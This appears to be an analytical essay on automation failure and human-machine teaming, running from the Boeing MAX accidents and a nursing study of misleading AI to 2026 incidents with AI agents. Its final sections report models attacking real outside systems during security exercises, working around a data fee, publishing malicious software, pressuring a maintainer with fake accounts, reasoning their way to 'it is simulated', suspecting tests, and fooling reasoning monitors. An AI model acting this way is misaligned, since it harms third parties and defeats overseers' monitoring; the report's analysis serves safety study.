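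Skraaning and Jamieson prefer a taxonomy of failure mechanisms. By a mechanism they mean a recognisable pattern in how a system behaves as an event unfolds, such as a loss of power or a change into an unexpected mode. They keep this separate from both its root cause and its effect on the operators. The taxonomy has three main groups:

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failures | The automation loses a function | Ice on an instrument removes a reliable airspeed reading |
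| Systemic automation failures | Parts of the system work badly together, or outside the conditions they were designed for | Automation compensates for a failing component and so hides the failure |
| Human–automation interaction breakdowns | The design does not suit the people who use it | The automation has hidden modes |

A separate group covers human and organisational slips, such as switching something off by accident. Skraaning and Jamieson would put the MAX's bad sensor input in the systemic group and the authority Boeing gave MCAS among the interaction breakdowns. Others have begun to use the scheme. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), for example, draws on it to propose a benchmark for automation failure.

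In one of the systemic mechanisms, a component fails and the automation continues toward its usual goals without detecting the failure. This is very close to Dekker and Woods's definition of literal-mindedness, which suggests that the two sides disagree less than the rejoinder's tone implies. The difference is that an experimenter can program this mechanism into a simulator and see what a crew does.

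Experimenters have so far rarely staged a systemic failure, the kind at the centre of the MAX accidents. The rejoinder cites a review of 164 studies of driving automation by Kanaan and Donmez, who matched 93 of them to the taxonomy. Of these, 82 used unexpected or hidden modes, and only two used a systemic failure. This supports Skraaning and Jamieson's complaint that experiments cover too narrow a range of failures. It also weakens their case against Woods somewhat, because if experimenters have rarely staged this kind of failure, the lack of experimental evidence is a poor guide to whether the idea can be tested.

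The taxonomy sorts failures but predicts nothing about them, so it is not a rival theory either. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that its categories affect people's performance differently. In their nuclear simulator studies, they are first trying to find out whether systemic failures cause operators difficulty at all. Their suggestion that some researchers follow "doctrines that bypass systematic experimentation" is a bit unfair to Woods, who ran a simulator study with Sarter three decades earlier.

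Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, takes a third position, that researchers should concentrate on what the automation tells the crew. Mumaw argues that an interface should convey, among other things, whether the data are valid and how to intervene, and the MAX pilots needed to know both. Skraaning and Jamieson find this approach too reactive and would rather identify recurring mechanisms before deciding how to prevent them. A better interface would have helped the MAX pilots, but the Ethiopian crew would still not have been strong enough to turn the wheel.

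### What a testable version would predict

To test the contrast, one has to state in advance what would count against it. The claim that the machine could not tell whether its model was correct hardly needs an experiment in the case of MCAS as Boeing first delivered it, since anyone can see from the design that it did not check the sensor against anything. The claim needs testing only for machines that do check their inputs, as the redesigned MCAS does, and the test should examine how they cope with errors that their designers did not think of.

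Suppose one team builds an automated system and another team, working independently, lists 40 faults that could make the system misjudge its situation. The builders see 20 of the faults and can prepare for them, but the other 20 stay secret until the test. Trained crews and the system then face all 40, mixed with normal situations so that false alarms are counted too. The contrast predicts that the system may match or beat the crews on the faults its builders knew about, but that its performance will drop sharply on the secret ones, while the crews' will drop less. If the system catches the secret faults as often as the crews do, with no more false alarms, the prediction is wrong.

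Keeping half the list secret also deals with the main difficulty created by Woods's rider, which is that a defender can always credit a machine's success to its engineers. The engineers could not have prepared the machine for faults they had never seen. To test the rider itself, researchers could stop all work on the software, change the routes and equipment over the following year, and repeat the test. Woods would expect the crews to adapt without outside help, and the machine's results to get worse until someone resumed work on the software.

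The experiment would have to separate the effect of being literal-minded from the effect of being disconnected from the world. Crews in a cockpit can feel the aircraft move and look out of the window, so they might outperform the machine only because they have more information. Giving some crews the same data as the machine would show how much of their advantage remains. The effect of having a stake in the outcome is harder to test, because nobody in a simulator is in danger.

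Experimenters would also have to change how they usually introduce failures. Loft, another commentator, points out that most studies, including Loft's own, use a fixed number of failures at random moments. Participants can then learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence work, Loft has seen people learn which situations the automation handles badly and predict when they will have to step in. Random failures remove most of the context that people are supposed to be sensitive to, so an experiment that uses them would be a poor test of the human half of Norbert's Contrast.

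### A re-analysis of eighteen incidents and accidents

Woods and colleagues at Ohio State have continued to work mainly from real cases. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025), a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. The researchers used "automation centered process tracing" to follow how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and were resolved in each event. Woods does not explain in the summary how they chose or coded the cases.

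Several of the findings describe what happened on the MAX. Automated systems can counteract or override a crew's attempts to recover, and too many alerts can hide the one that matters. When automation acts incorrectly, it can also speed up events, leaving the crew less time to diagnose the problem. Other findings concern interactions between automated systems. One system can hide another's incorrect behaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.

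The study is also relevant to the argument about the second sensor. Rayo and colleagues found that automatic protections against failure can fail too, by missing a problem or by raising a false alarm that leads the crew to do the wrong thing. They also found that hidden connections can make supposedly independent backups fail together. These findings are reasons to ask what the crew will see when a backup fails, though they don't justify leaving it out.

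One of the broader themes Woods lists is the crew's "central role" in resolving misbehaviour by reconfiguring the automation: switching parts of it off, changing modes, or moving control to another system. The Lion Air captain who used the cut-off switches did this. But crews find this work difficult, partly because of the hidden mode changes and late, abrupt handovers described in the earlier cockpit studies, and partly because it may be unclear which system has authority over what. This account presents people more as the part of the system left to sort out the mismatch, often with poor tools, than as reliable judges of context.

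Nearly all the findings in the summary are about what automation "can" do. Eighteen cases are enough to support such claims, but like Woods's earlier accident studies, they cannot show how often these things happen. The way cases reach researchers also skews the sample. A crew that rescues an aircraft from misbehaving automation may well file a report, which can then end up in a study. If the automation corrects a pilot's mistake early enough, there may be no incident to report. The study's title mentions both how automation helped and how it hindered, but the six main findings Woods lists are all about hindrance. To compare the two, researchers would need recordings from a large number of ordinary flights, including those on which a protection system activated briefly and nobody reported it.

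## Human–AI teams and autonomous agents, 2004 to 2026

If a machine cannot tell that its model of the situation is wrong, someone else has to notice in time to act. The Ethiopian crew noticed but ran out of time. Designers therefore have to build machines whose actions people can predict and redirect. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked for observability and directability for this reason. Two years later, Woods and a larger group tried to explain how people who work together predict and redirect each other's actions so easily.

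### Common ground

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) opens with an example from an operating theatre. A patient's heart rate had fallen, and the junior anaesthetist's treatment had then pushed it too high. The senior anaesthetist returned, looked at the monitors and remarked that the patient was "nice and tachycardic" (the heart was beating fast). The junior replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic" (beating slowly). From this the senior understood that a slow heartbeat had come first, and the two could start looking for its cause.

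Those few words were enough because both doctors knew that in this operation a fast heart was safer than a slow one, and each could rely on the other knowing it. Klein and colleagues call this common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a joint task share. People have to keep checking and repairing it. They do so under what the researchers call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together, give up some convenience for the joint task, and warn the others before dropping out. For example, if Alice has agreed to let Bob follow her home from a party because he doesn't know the way, she has to drive more slowly and avoid the complicated short cut. Without that agreement, Bob may see her turning down one side street after another, decide that she is lost, and drive off.

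In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pilots had entered altitude limits for their approach when air traffic control moved them to another runway. The limits still applied, but the computer deleted the limits when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood the deletion, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A human copilot would have kept the limits without being told, because the change of runway gave no reason to drop them.

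A companion article by Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, turns the theory into requirements for machines. A machine should show what it is doing, accept redirection, recognise when its human partners are in trouble, and be able to renegotiate goals when the situation changes. These requirements partly conflict, because the more a machine adapts to its user, the harder it becomes for the user to predict.

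Klein and colleagues did not expect any machine to meet the requirements in full. At best, they thought, a software agent might some day join a team as a young child can, with a "literal-minded interpretation of language and events". The phrase covers both senses of "literal-minded": misreading language, which leads to the fairy-tale failure, and misreading events, which leads to a mistaken world model.

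### Whether "teammate" is the right word

Klein and colleagues report an objection from Clancey, who thought "teamwork" was the wrong word for anything so shallow and preferred to call such a program an assistant. In his view, real collaboration requires having a project of one's own as well as a task. Klein and colleagues largely accept the difference but keep the term because they think it can help designers avoid coordination failures.

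That is a reasonable defence for designers. An engineer who asks what a good copilot would do with the altitude limits will probably build a better flight computer. The word "teammate" is riskier for users, who may take it to mean that the machine will tell them when it can't handle a situation. Alice's agreement is worth something to Bob partly because she would mind losing him, and according to Norbert's Contrast, machines have no such stake. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), co-written by Woods, makes the related point that only people can be "problem holders", responsible for what happens.

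They also separate two meanings of "autonomy": how much a machine can do without help, and how much it may do without permission. They define over-trust as giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Calling a program a teammate could easily encourage over-trust, since the word suggests more freedom without adding any ability. "Assistant" seems more accurate, and designers can keep the list of requirements whichever word they use.

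### Nurses with a fallible assistant

In the December 2025 talk on AI agents, Woods repeated the definition of literal-mindedness and credited the warning to Wiener. Woods argued that people will delegate more authority to software as it becomes more capable, so its misbehaviour will have larger consequences. This could be true even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Woods proposed displays that show what each software agent will do next, but conceded that nobody yet has the tools to build them at scale. Woods also proposed testing people and machines together on work disrupted by unexpected events.

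Woods summarised one such study as finding that AI help was sometimes useful and sometimes harmful as the problem's difficulty varied, and that the AI's explanations did not improve joint performance. The slide does not name the study, but the findings match a large experiment by Mike Rayo, Dane Morey and colleagues. According to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the results in June 2025.

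*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

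These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and other patients when they worked alone. Suppose emergencies were rated 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of three points. The most misleading predictions would then lower an emergency patient's rating by about three points, so a nurse would be no more worried about that patient than about a stable one. The most accurate predictions would improve a rating by less than two points.

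Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, though an explanation might help someone who could use it to spot a bad prediction.

The results cast some doubt on the human half of the contrast. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, which are the cases where a context-sensitive person should be able to correct a literal-minded machine. But when the algorithm gave a misleading prediction in these cases, participants consistently got them wrong too. This goes further than Woods's 1985 doubts about computers that offer their own answers, because here the answer seems to have made people less able to see what they would otherwise have seen.

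Nearly all the participants were students, and they worked from records without seeing or talking to a patient. Nurses on a ward have more context and might do better, although the researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes. The study also does not show how often misleading predictions would occur in a real hospital. A tool that was very helpful in nine cases out of ten and badly wrong in the tenth would improve average performance, but the hospital would still want to know about the tenth case.

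### Driverless cars on an average day and at a closed road

Driverless cars raise the same problem with averages. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has reported in its own safety analyses that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. Such an average does not show how a car handles a situation its designers did not expect. For example, a driverless car might come to a freeway closed for construction, where highway patrol cars are holding back traffic, and try to drive around them.

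This imagined case fits the machine half of the contrast fairly well, though Woods does not use driverless cars as an example in the talk. Most drivers who see a row of patrol cars across a freeway understand that the usual rules no longer apply, even if they have never seen one before. Unlike a thermostat, the driverless car is connected to the world through cameras pointed at the scene, but it fails to work out what the scene means for it.

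A car that makes such a mistake at a roadblock can still be much safer than a human driver over ordinary miles, which are most of them, because it never gets drunk or looks at a phone. People drive into closures too, and nobody can say that the cars handle them worse without knowing how often people do this. The contrast is a reason to test the cars separately on unusual scenes and to make sure that someone can redirect them quickly. It is not a reason to prefer a human driver, because it makes no prediction about average safety.

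### Language models and what people leave unsaid

Woods gave the talk before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems, and the investigators were studying other questions. Any link between the incidents and Norbert's Contrast is therefore an inference from Woods's definition, and the conclusion depends on which of the two senses of "literal-minded" one uses.

Language models have largely overcome the simplest form of the fairy-tale failure. In 2004, Klein and colleagues gave the example of a traveller who wants the least confusing route. Navigation software could find the fastest or shortest route, but which route is least confusing depends on what the traveller already knows. A current model would probably suggest main roads with few turns, and could ask which landmarks the traveller would recognise. It can also usually work out what a badly worded request means,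 so a thermostat, which cannot go beyond its setting, is a poor comparison.

Unstated limits are harder for a machine to respect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several things that Claude models did during testing and ordinary work. They submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic says the impact was minimal. The company gives few details, but the second example looks like a modern monkey's paw. People who ask for data normally assume that the helper will not get around a fee to obtain it, so they do not mention this limit.

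The more serious incidents happened in security exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had instead gained access to real outside systems. Taken literally, the instructions asked only for the data, and none of them said which systems the model could attack. A human security tester would know without being told that strangers' computers were off limits.

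### Agents with the evidence in front of them

The same instructions also falsely stated that the models had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. This fits Dekker and Woods's definition of literal-mindedness almost exactly.

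By September, Anthropic no longer thought this explanation was the whole story, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The explanation had come from the models' written reasoning. When the investigators reran the models with altered evidence, the models behaved quite differently from one another.

Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to the definition. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company and the name matched that of the fictional target. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later discovered its mistake and stopped. Such machines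 can therefore sometimes detect that their world model is wrong, though the research model kept attacking in most reruns.

Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case to fit to Norbert's Contrast. It published harmful software in a public library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, and real systems installed the software. When investigators showed other copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could interpret the evidence, but while pursuing its task, it mostly interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue.

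The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident with the same model, though in this case it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

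In the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mistaken world model could explain the attack. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation.

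With about four additions, the model's output in most samples stated that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

A mistaken world model cannot easily explain these results. If the model had simply not known that the maintainer was real, telling it so should have stopped the attack, just as a correct reading stops the thermostat from overheating the room. Telling it the facts did not work, but an explicit prohibition usually did. This looks more like the fairy-tale sense of "literal-minded", because the model continued its assigned task without inferring from the facts the limit that any decent person would have inferred. Wiener's 1964 point that learning does not add what the criterion omits may explain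 why. But Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and did not find a single one, so this remains a guess.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the model made about the maintainer, all of them supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 would argue that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Unlike a faulty sensor's errors, the model's errors consistently favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", a term normally used for people. The model's behaviour resembles that of Wiener's generals, who played down the damage of an atomic war.

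A serious objection to the experiment is that the situation really was simulated, so a model that said so was right and may have attacked because it saw through the 16 additions. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of this part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation. But Mythos 5 gave the opposite answer when they questioned it directly, and in the original incident the maintainer was real. Anthropic's results differ somewhat, because in its own incident Mythos 5 stopped when the investigators gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The two groups used different tasks and evidence, so it is hard to say how much proof the model usually needs. Both found that it could acknowledge more risk of harm without changing what it did.

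In Anthropic's reconstruction of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement. This is compatible with Woods's qualification about continued effort but does not test it, because nobody has stopped the effort to see whether the behaviour returns.

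Some of the improvement may also come from models suspecting a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this partly explains why Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. They also found that more recent Anthropic models are more aware that they may be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Unlike a thermostat, these models sometimes consider which world they are in. But to show that a model can tell a test from real use, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work, since some models already describe real use as a simulation.

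### Who notices?

In Anthropic's incidents, the teaming argument failed at its first step because no person noticed in time. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part. Anthropic found the first three incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find a fourth, from January 2026, until August, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. People cannot read that many, so Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. One theme of Woods's talk is that people need new ways to see what is going on when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation.

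A model's written reasoning answers the old cockpit question of why the machine is doing something, but monitors that read this reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them. Like the model, they accepted its argument that everything was simulated. The nurses had the same difficulty, since they could see the AI's annotations but could not reliably tell when its prediction was wrong.

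Checks that could block an action as it happened did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and the filters it puts on public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The testers had run the models without those filters to measure what they could do. Klein and colleagues had recommended controls of this kind in 2004, as rules that people can change at any time, enforced from outside the agent so that a faulty agent cannot exempt itself.
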